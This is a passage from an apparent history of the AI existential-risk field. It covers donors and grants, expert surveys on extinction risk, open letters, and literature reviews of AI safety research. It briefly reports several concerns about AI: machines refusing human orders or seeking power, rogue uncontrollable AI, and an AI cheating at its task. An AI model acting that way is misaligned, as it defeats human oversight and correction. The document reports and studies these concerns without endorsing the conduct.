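In the winter of 2005–06, Peter Thiel matched other donors' gifts to the Institute up to $100,000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Early in 2011, the Institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised in the past year. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show higher revenue for 2010, at $914,898. Thiel's share was therefore between a quarter and a half, depending on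 which figure is right and how closely the two periods match.

In notes on the interview with the Institute's staff, Karnofsky (2011) agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk, and that a friendly one would do enormous good if somebody could build it first. But he did not think the Institute's work would help bring that about. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products. He also refused to support a project just because a tiny chance of success multiplied by an astronomical benefit gives a large number. The staff said they didn't rely on that argument either.

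Five years later Karnofsky was at Open Philanthropy, which was beginning to spend heavily on AI safety. He had accepted the main premises well before he had that money to give away. However, his scepticism about the Institute also put pressure on it to become more academic. Staff told him that one way they were trying to prove themselves was by publishing in traditional journals, and that Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were looking for places in academia where the group's ideas might fit.

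Jaan Tallinn also examined the argument before funding the work. According to the same notes, he spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal and found nobody.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, credits Tallinn with $1,631,447 and the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000. Tallinn's influence was probably larger than this suggests, because he also gave through intermediaries. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative once distributed his money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund later took over. Together they gave MIRI another $4.5 million, though some of that may have come from other people. Brian and Sabine Atkins are not on the list, because it includes only donors who gave at least $5,000 and want public recognition.

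### Larger grants from 2015

Elon Musk greatly increased the available funding in January 2015 by giving $10 million for research grants, which the Future of Life Institute distributed. This American charity, which Tallinn had co-founded, was less than a year old. Fortune (2020) reports that Bostrom's views on superintelligence had influenced Musk, who also gave money to FHI. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers then won $1.8 million in the charity's first round of grants. Bostrom's institute therefore received money, through the charity, from a donor he had influenced.

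Two funders with no particular commitment to the cause also paid large sums. The European Research Council gave FHI €2 million to study how people should make decisions under deep uncertainty about risks, and whether they can do better than the precautionary principle. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust promised £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Trust had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). The grant would pay for about ten new postdoctoral posts, and its length meant that researchers could start to think of the subject as a career.

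Open Philanthropy became the main funder soon afterwards. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) explains why it gave FHI £1.6 million, and its *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) covers the much larger award of July 2018. Open Philanthropy also supported GPI's running costs, partly through Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity in the effective altruism movement. At Berkeley, it paid for computers for the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

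A $1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute let CSER offer its director a full five-year post, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). Matthew Connelly took up the post that July. Tallinn had helped to found both organisations.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | When | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Yudkowsky's fellowship, Singularity Institute | $24,000 a year, plus housing | Until 2002 | Yudkowsky |
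| Thiel Foundation | MIRI | $1.6 million | Total, apparently ending in 2015 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Jaan Tallinn | MIRI | $1.6 million directly | Total to April 2026 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Oxford Martin School | FHI | £2.5 million | 2006–2014 | Sandberg |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | FHI | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 | Sandberg |
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute's grants programme | $10 million | 2015 | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
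| Future of Life Institute | FHI researchers | $1.8 million | 2015 | Sandberg |
| Leverhulme Trust | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | £10 million over ten years | Announced 2015 | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| European Research Council | FHI | €2 million | By 2017 | Sandberg |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6 million | 2017 | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | *Timeline of AI safety* |
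| Open Philanthropy | FHI | Up to £13.4 million | 2018 | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Washington | $55 million over five years | 2019 | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| Open Philanthropy | GPI, running costs | £2.1 million | After August 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy | GPI, running costs | £2.4 million | After February 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
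| Future of Life Institute | CSER, director's post | $1 million | By July 2023 | Future of Life Institute |
| Open Philanthropy | Steinhardt's lab, Berkeley | $2.6 million over three years | By 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $15.9 million | Total to April 2026 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |

The biggest grants went to organizations other than the philosophers' groups at Oxford and Cambridge. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI about fifteen times as much as it gave FHI. Its 2019 grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and other technologies for American policymakers, was more than two and a half times all its grants to FHI combined.

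### FHI's accounts as an example

FHI's income shows how easily a funding record can mislead. Sandberg writes that from 2005 to 2016 the institute got 60% of its money from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. He also gives the sums:

- The Martin School paid £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million from 2012 to 2014, which makes £2.5 million.
- Amlin paid £0.9 million.
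- Private individuals gave £760,000.

These add up to £4.16 million, and the shares are 60%, 22% and 18%, close to his rounded figures. A private donor also gave £225,000 towards the programme on future technology. If that gift is not already part of the £760,000, the total rises to about £4.4 million and the Martin School's share falls to 57%.

The figures are also consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2014 estimate that academic and industry funders supplied more than 80%. But the split leaves out money that Sandberg mentions elsewhere, including the European Union's funding for the enhancement project, €2 million from the European Research Council and $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute.

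These omissions matter most at the end of the period. The £4.16 million averages about £380,000 a year over eleven years, but in March 2017 Open Philanthropy put FHI's income at around £1 million a year and said that most of it came from academic grants. FHI had grown quickly after *Superintelligence*. A reader relying only on the 60-20-20 split would miss much of that growth and think public research funders had played almost no part in it.

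It is uncertain when the Oxford Martin School's funding ended. The school has given 2012 as the year its direct funding ended, but its *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) dates the end of its funding to 2015.

The 2018 award was £13.3 million, according to the university's announcement. That was about three times FHI's listed income for the previous eleven years, and the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Bostrom compared technology to a galloping stallion and human wisdom to an unsteady foal, and called the money "a nice apple specifically for the foal".

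However, £13.3 million was the most FHI could receive. Oxford announced £6 million up front, with the rest set aside for hiring. Open Philanthropy gives a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years and says it had committed $12,250,810, or roughly £9.4 million at $1.30 to the pound. The committed amount is just over twice the earlier total, not three times. Sandberg adds that much of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped FHI from hiring.

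Open Philanthropy's database lists eight grants to FHI, worth $20.4 million in total. Only one, the $2 million of general support from 2017, is listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The 2018 award is under "Global Catastrophic Risks", although much of it was for work on AI. A count of AI funding based on these headings would therefore include less than a tenth of the total. The headings also don't show that about $5.6 million was for doctoral students and the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute. Open Philanthropy was funding people who would go on to work elsewhere, as well as FHI's own papers.

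### Cryptocurrency and the collapse of FTX

Cryptocurrency made several of the field's donors much richer, and their giving rose and fell with the market. The clearest example is MIRI, which took in less than $2.4 million in every year from 2010 to 2016, according to ProPublica. Its revenue rose to $5.9 million in 2017, a good year for cryptocurrency prices, and to $25.6 million in 2021, then fell to $1.9 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 and a two-year grant of $7.7 million in 2020, so cryptocurrency does not explain all of the increase.

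The largest donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) may be an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists this investor first, above Open Philanthropy, among donors who have given at least $500,000. Where the amounts are known, donors are listed from largest to smallest. If the whole list follows that order, the investor gave more than $15.9 million, and the investor and Open Philanthropy together supplied about half of the $65 million that MIRI took in from 2010 to 2024.

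Tallinn's grants also grew with the price of Ethereum. *Timeline of AI safety* puts them at $15–20 million in 2021, much of it for AI safety.

The exchange FTX briefly looked like a second funder on the scale of Open Philanthropy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist, and its Future Fund began making grants for AI safety in 2022. The same year, people from FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research led a very large investment in Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. When FTX collapsed in November, the Future Fund collapsed too, and many projects that had counted on its money did not know whether they could continue. They also could not be sure of keeping money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover its earlier gifts.

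FTX can't have had much influence on where the framing came from, because its fund started more than a decade after Yudkowsky and Bostrom had set out the main argument and lasted less than a year. But FTX's failure showed how much the newer organisations depended on a few fortunes, some of them invested in the same kind of asset. MIRI was less exposed than most. Its list of past donors shows $132,226 from Alameda, a small sum compared with its other large gifts.

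MIRI has since been spending what it received in 2021. In 2024 it spent $6.5 million and took in $1.5 million, of which about $600,000 was donations. Another anonymous Ethereum investor made a gift in 2026, probably of between $1.6 million and $5.4 million, judging by its place on the donor list.

### Did the money choose the framing?

Most of the main ideas were on the mailing lists by 2003, before large donors appeared. Pay cannot have attracted Yudkowsky to the subject, although it later rose. MIRI reported paying him just under $600,000 in 2024.

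At least one person outside the group, the legal scholar Richard Posner, reached a similar conclusion. He discussed the risk at some length in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. In a blog post quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI described his analysis as probably independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky but mostly consistent with them. However, Posner feared that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a "dumber species", while Yudkowsky feared a machine that kept pursuing the wrong goal it already had. MIRI would welcome an independent ally, but Posner's book did come out before any of the large grants.

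The timing of the main donors' involvement supports the same conclusion. Karnofsky, Tallinn and Musk all met the argument before they funded work on it. They could still have changed the field afterwards, but they did not have to invent a framing because they already found an existing one persuasive.

When FHI was short of money, its funders moved it away from AI. For example, it worked with the insurer Amlin on a risk created by insurers' use of the same few mathematical models of catastrophes. One mistake in a model could hurt many insurers at once, as shared mistakes had hurt banks in the financial crisis of 2007–08. By 2015 FHI had developed a way to score how much of this risk a company faced. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it to another Oxford institute. Funders did not fully control the research, or FHI would have become a centre for insurance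 and medical ethics.

Open Philanthropy's money came with fewer conditions, so it let the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) do more of what it already wanted to do. FHI put £1 million of the 2017 grant into reserves, which rose from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. It could then offer somebody a job without waiting to hear about a grant application. FHI said the money would make it less dependent on "large block academic grants" and would support its four existing research themes. These were much the same areas it had listed in its 2016 review, before the grant.

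MIRI's recent change of direction is also hard to attribute to donors. In 2023 Yudkowsky was campaigning publicly to halt the development of advanced AI, and in 2024 MIRI set up a team to work on governance. Its donations were falling at the time. Reserves from 2021 gave it the freedom to change direction, but no large new donor appears to have funded the change.

That is fairly strong evidence that donors did not create the framing, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect on it, because a funder can shape a field by choosing which existing groups grow.

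Open Philanthropy made such choices partly based on shared values. In the 2017 write-up, it listed the researchers' "values aligned with effective altruism" among FHI's strengths and said the grant was relevant to its interest in growing the movement. Nick Beckstead, who investigated this grant and the 2018 award, had worked at FHI. For two later grants, to hire research scholars and create doctoral posts, Open Philanthropy let a "Committee for Effective Altruism Support" set the amounts.

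None of this was secret, and there are innocent reasons for it. Few people outside the movement knew enough about the subject to judge an application, and Beckstead criticized his former colleagues as well as praising them. He warned in the 2017 write-up that junior researchers got little guidance, that much of FHI's best work depended on Bostrom, and that the institute had limited expertise in machine learning and policy. But a researcher who thought the movement's whole approach was mistaken would have had a harder time showing "aligned" values, however good the research. The applications that Open Philanthropy turned down would show whether this happened often.

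MIRI's donor list shows the same overlap on a smaller scale. It includes Nate Soares, who later ran the organisation; Victoria Krakovna, who became a safety researcher at DeepMind; and the writers Scott Siskind and Zvi Mowshowitz. Some of the people who developed and publicised the argument also helped fund that work, so it is not always possible to separate the donors' views from the field's.

The Leverhulme grant offers a rare comparison, because some of the same people wrote for a different kind of funder, a general research charity. Staff at CSER developed the proposal, and Bostrom and Stuart Russell were to lead the new centre's branches at Oxford and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh described a remit that went beyond superintelligence and catastrophic risk to include autonomous weapons and other near-term problems. The Cambridge academics may have wanted this anyway, but the charity was willing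 to pay for a programme that did not separate future dangers from present ones.

Open Philanthropy organised its giving differently: as of 2025, its website listed AI as a focus area only under global catastrophic risks, next to biosecurity and forecasting. A researcher studying discrimination by hiring software would have found no obvious category to apply under. This doesn't mean the foundation thought such work worthless, since it was looking for problems that others neglected. Still, when the largest funder in a field pays for one half of a subject, young researchers who need a salary will tend to treat that half as a separate field. Funding is more likely to have strengthened the separation from present harms than any of the other four features.

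The evidence about technical remedies is more mixed. Open Philanthropy bought computers for Steinhardt's experiments and supported MIRI's mathematics. But it complained that FHI had too little experience of policy, and it gave its $55 million grant to a policy centre. In 2025 it gave another $2.5 million to RAND, an American policy research organisation, to spend at its president's discretion. So the field's largest funder helped to extend the remedies from engineering to government, while still leaving the work mostly to experts.

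Donors did not always control even the topics studied at the places they supported. Musk's gift and Tallinn's involvement had made the Future of Life Institute one of the best-known organisations concerned with AI. But when the institute described what CSER had achieved in 2022, the two papers it named were about extreme climate change and huge volcanic eruptions.

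## How far researchers took up the idea: surveys, open letters and citation counts

Grants show which work donors wanted to support, but not whether AI researchers outside the funded groups found the argument convincing. People have tried to measure that by surveying researchers, collecting signatures on open letters and counting papers.

### The survey for Bostrom's book

AI researchers disagreed about the danger almost twenty years before the Extropians opened their list. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Some answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of these called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

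In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite Michie's poll as a forerunner of the one they ran from FHI in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to imagine a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents estimated how soon such a machine would lead to one that greatly surpassed every human in most professions, and assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

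| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average chance of "extremely bad" | Median chance of the leap within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% | 10% |
| Participants in two 2012 Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% | 5% |
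| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% | 5% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% | 10% |

The paper's best-known result is that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. However, 115 of the 170 replies came from the conference groups, which were much more worried than the other two groups. Müller had organised the 2011 conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the Oxford ones, so these respondents knew who was asking. The figure was 21% among the most cited authors and 19% among the Greek researchers, but these estimates are also rough, since they come from only 55 people.

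The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker in 2011, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it biased and "a waste of time". They printed his refusal. To find out whether other sceptics had also stayed away, they pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three responded, too few to tell.

The invitation to the most cited authors said that Bostrom would use the results in *Superintelligence*. In their paper, he and Müller concluded that the answers were "reason enough" to study the effects of superintelligence before it was too late. Their survey thus became an argument for the kind of work their own institute did. Later writers did not always mention this connection. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) attributes the dates for human-level AI to a survey that Bostrom "cites", which suggests that someone else conducted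 it.

### Asking the authors of AI papers

Katja Grace leads surveys for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. She and her colleagues wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues instead of choosing experts by hand. They heard from 352 researchers in 2016 (a 21% response rate), 738 in 2022 (17%) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). The first two surveys covered the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and the third added four more venues.

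*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The researchers offered respondents $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would not be more likely than others to answer. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and the researchers randomly varied the wording to test whether it affected the answers.

For one question, respondents assumed that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, as Critch and Krueger report, and 5% again in 2023. From 2022 to 2023, the average fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

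These falls came in the year of ChatGPT and the public warnings about extinction. In the same year, respondents brought their forecast for such machines forward from 2060 to 2047, but their answers to this question showed no increase in fear of AI.

Grace and her colleagues also asked each respondent directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", using one of three questions.

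| Possibility in the 2023 question | Replies | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers to the second question are too high to be consistent with the answers to the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the second question's median was twice as high, and the same thing had happened in 2022. Yudkowsky had warned about this error in his 2008 chapter on human judgement. People often find a specific story more believable than a broader claim that includes it.

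Wording had even larger effects on dates. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but not to be able to take over every occupation until 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, and Grace and her colleagues could not fully explain the gap. They also cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower if they first saw examples of very unlikely events with their odds. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers.

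The 5% is therefore poor evidence of how likely extinction is, but better evidence that a typical AI researcher would not rule it out.

A minority of very high estimates pulls up the average, so writers who want a larger figure can quote it instead of the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the average answer to the hundred-year question, which was 14.4%, while the median was 5%. It argues that such estimates show the risk deserves serious attention "rather than dismissal as science fiction".

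### Who asked, and who answered

About 85% of the people Grace's team reached in 2023 did not take part, and critics suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to respond. Grace agrees in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) that AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to respond, but argues that there were too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

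This is a good reply to the charge that activists swamped the survey, but it also suggests that many respondents had not worked out their estimates. Someone who writes 5% but can't remember ever thinking about superhuman machines may mean only that the outcome seems unlikely and they aren't sure.

Sceptics could also have opened the survey, seen what it was about and left. Grace reports that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left because of the extinction questions. Other differences in who took part were small or would have lowered the survey's estimates of extinction risk. For example, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond but gave higher estimates.

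Grace's team had ties to the people whose ideas it was testing. She writes that the affiliations on the invitation connect her group with the AI safety community, and her team thanks Jaan Tallinn and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, for their help in the 2024 paper. She also says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team had no need to please funders. That easy funding is also a sign of how much people in the field wanted the results.

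Grace says that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and that the surveys disproved this. Her 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, a mainstream AI journal, has since published the 2023 survey, in a version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. It reports thousands of AI authors' answers about a risk that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had once argued about by email.

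Surveys by people with no stake in the argument would be a useful check. Grace compares her survey with one that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025. Theirs had about 50% more respondents but a lower response rate, at only 4%. She considers its methods worse in most respects, though she is hardly a neutral judge.

### The newest surveys

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Other researchers had begun asking why experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts know machine learning very well but have had little contact with the central ideas of AI safety. Opinion surveys can easily fail to show this, because respondents can give a probability of extinction without knowing Bostrom's argument.

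Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees answered a version of Grace's first extinction question before an event at Harvard, giving an average estimate of 50.5%. Their median fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' median. They had chosen to attend an event about the danger, but the organisers had also changed the question's wording slightly, and more than two years of AI progress had passed since Grace's survey.

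*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace's team asked respondents what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current speed and 38% a faster one. The 2023 survey did not offer stopping as an option, so the difference between the two surveys may overstate the change in opinion. Still, only a minority preferred slower progress in 2023, and the newer result suggests that slowing down may now be a majority preference.

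Experts' predictions can go wrong even over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best AI systems to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Results soon afterwards suggested that the forecasts were much too low. If experts cannot predict a test score a year ahead, their estimates of extinction risk deserve little weight as forecasts, though they still show what experts believe.

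### What people signed

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a private conference on AI's future in Puerto Rico. It brought together people worried about superintelligence, including Bostrom and Musk, and leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis. Days later the institute published an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people eventually signed, among them Stephen Hawking, Peter Norvig and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research. Musk donated money for research grants almost immediately after the letter was published.

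The letter was easy to sign because it committed people to very little. It mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. Russell, Max Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the list of research priorities that went with it, and they put unemployment, privacy and the legal liability of self-driving cars alongside the control of far more capable machines. A signer could support the whole list while caring only about the cars. LeCun is the clearest example, since he later put the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

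The conference still mattered because it let well-known AI researchers publicly support work on controlling AI without sounding like transhumanists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* took a similar approach the following year.

By 2023 the language had become much stronger. In a letter that March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI Going Rogue?*, 2026). The letter warned of "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace people. Musk, Bengio and Russell signed it, but the main AI companies did not pause.

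Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Politicians soon quoted it.

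The people who signed the sentence were very different, but they agreed that AI could cause extinction and that this mattered. They did not say how AI might cause it, how quickly it could happen, or whether the loss of future generations made it worse. They also did not say what anyone should do, so the heads of three AI companies could sign the warning and continue building AI.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence called for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. Other signers included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon (a former adviser to Donald Trump) and Susan Rice (a former adviser to Barack Obama).

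Signing was still not legally binding, but someone who ran an AI company could hardly have signed and carried on as before. The list of worries had also grown to include lost jobs and threats to civil liberties and national security. The demand for public consent was close to what Hibbard had wanted on the SL4 mailing list in 2003.

Warnings in 2026 repeated some of the mailing lists' oldest concerns. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In October, 22 scholars including Hinton and Bengio warned in a paper from a Cambridge programme on AI policy that an intelligence explosion might be closer than people think. A year of AI progress might take only five weeks, according to Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、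 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper.

Signatures are weaker evidence of general opinion than surveys, because nobody counts the people who saw a letter and declined to sign. They are better evidence of what individuals think, because signers put their names and reputations behind a claim. Hinton and Bengio did not come from the mailing lists, and both were eminent long before large donors arrived. Their warnings fit the explanation that progress in AI itself spread the concern, although both must have known of Bostrom's version of the argument by 2023.

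### Counting papers

Studies of the published literature reach very different conclusions. Bareis and colleagues found a small body of work about AI escaping human control, much of it speculative. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found a broad engineering field in which few papers discuss extinction. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, mapped the literature on all kinds of global disasters. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom.

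| Study | Where they looked | How they chose papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jehn and colleagues | OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research | Any mention of "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 3,437 before filtering |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 AI conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 216 safety and ethics keywords, then a language model's judgement | 6,442 of 102,329 |
| Bareis and colleagues | Scopus and Web of Science, two research databases | AI with existential or catastrophic risk or human extinction, or "rogue" or uncontrollable AI | 81 of 233 |
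| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Scopus and Web of Science, plus papers linked to 11 influential ones | AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" | 383 of 2,783 |

The most useful comparison is between Bareis's team and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, because both searched the same two databases less than a year apart. Much of the difference in their results comes from their search words. An engineer who wants a program to classify blurred photographs correctly will call it "robust", even if she has never thought about superintelligence. Papers on noise and unusual data were the largest group that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

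Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe. They are right that much AI safety work developed independently of the mailing lists, but searching for "robust" made that finding almost inevitable. They acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. They also stopped searching on 1 November 2023, before the large volume of work that followed ChatGPT had reached the databases.

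Bareis's team had the opposite problem, because it searched for papers about extinction or rogue AI and kept only those that focused mainly on existential risk. A short experimental paper on an AI that cheats at its task would probably not qualify, even if its authors wrote it because they feared extinction. The team also relied on the two databases, which excluded books and blogs, although it notes that such writing dominates the debate.

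Within those limits, the review is the closest look at what academics did with the idea. Many of the papers it covers treat consciousness, self-awareness or feelings as part of what would make an AI uncontrollable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on any of these, since a machine can pursue the wrong goal without feeling anything. Some academics had therefore replaced the original argument with one closer to science fiction.

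Other papers in the review also used calculations, as people on the mailing lists had. Several used Grace's 2016 survey to estimate when human-level AI might arrive, so survey results became premises for further academic work. One author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the papers discussed the money, chips, electricity or politics that AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues see such omissions as a way of making disaster seem more plausible, and they describe some authors' confidence as "almost messianic". They openly criticize this literature, but their sample also includes papers by philosophers who argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion and against the moral weight that others give to the far future.

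Several members of Jehn's team work at CSER or at a charity that plans for global food disasters, and everyone who sorted the papers had experience in the field. They found that the literature grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It fell into ten groups, including AI, climate change, pandemics and transhumanism. The transhumanist group remained after the team filtered the papers, partly because early researchers such as Bostrom were involved in both transhumanism and existential risk research.

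Their search picked up many irrelevant papers, since doctors also write about "existential risk" when a patient faces a serious illness. To remove them, the team linked papers whose reference lists overlapped and dropped those with little or no connection to the rest. This is a sensible way to find a research community, but it tends to miss people who reached the same conclusion independently. Papers by a scientist who worried about AI and extinction without reading Bostrom or anyone who cited him would be among the first dropped. The team did check the unconnected papers by hand and restored a few.

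Overlapping references don't show agreement either. A philosopher who cites Bostrom in order to refute him lands in the same group as his followers.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the collaborations in their network were between authors in the same camp, safety or ethics. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two camps. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7%.

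The division is real, since it was much larger than in randomly shuffled versions of the network. It is less clear how unusual it is, because scientists mostly write with people who share their speciality, and Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with two other specialities, such as computer vision and translation. They also labelled papers by keyword. A paper counted as purely about safety if every keyword found in it came from the safety list, and as mixed if even one came from the ethics list. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed, so the camps share more vocabulary than the headline figure suggests.

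In the same study, papers purely about safety made up less than 3% of everything the 12 conferences published, which gives a rough idea of the subject's share of mainstream AI research. Many of those papers concerned present-day systems. Far more AI researchers say that extinction is possible than work on safety.

### Which parts of the framing spread

Academics adopted the idea in several forms. The most common among AI researchers in general seems to be a diluted version that keeps the possibility of extinction but drops most of the argument for it. More of the original idea survives in a small specialist literature, while much of the engineering research now called "safety" has other origins.

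Researchers were most divided over the goal-directed agent. In 2023, Grace's team asked them how likely it was that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The typical respondent gave only one trait, seeking power, less than an even chance. Yet 54% thought that Russell's version of the problem, in which a machine gives you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want, was very important or among the most important in the field. Researchers could accept that machines might follow instructions too literally without believing that the machines would try to take over. Most did not consider Russell's problem more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

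Few respondents expected the sudden leap that Yudkowsky had defended against Goertzel. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years of matching them, the same figure that Müller and Bostrom had found a decade earlier. But respondents still took Good's idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, and thought the general argument for it about as likely to be right as wrong, as respondents had in 2016.

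The share of surveyed researchers who wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. However, Grace's definition of such research included making AI easier to understand and studying policy, so respondents could support it without sharing MIRI's hopes or fears.

The calculation about future generations spread least outside philosophy. Grace's extinction questions mention "permanent and severe disempowerment", which echoes the second half of Bostrom's definition, but respondents could answer them without counting future people. Among the authors whose papers Bareis and colleagues reviewed, some relied on the calculation and others rejected it outright.

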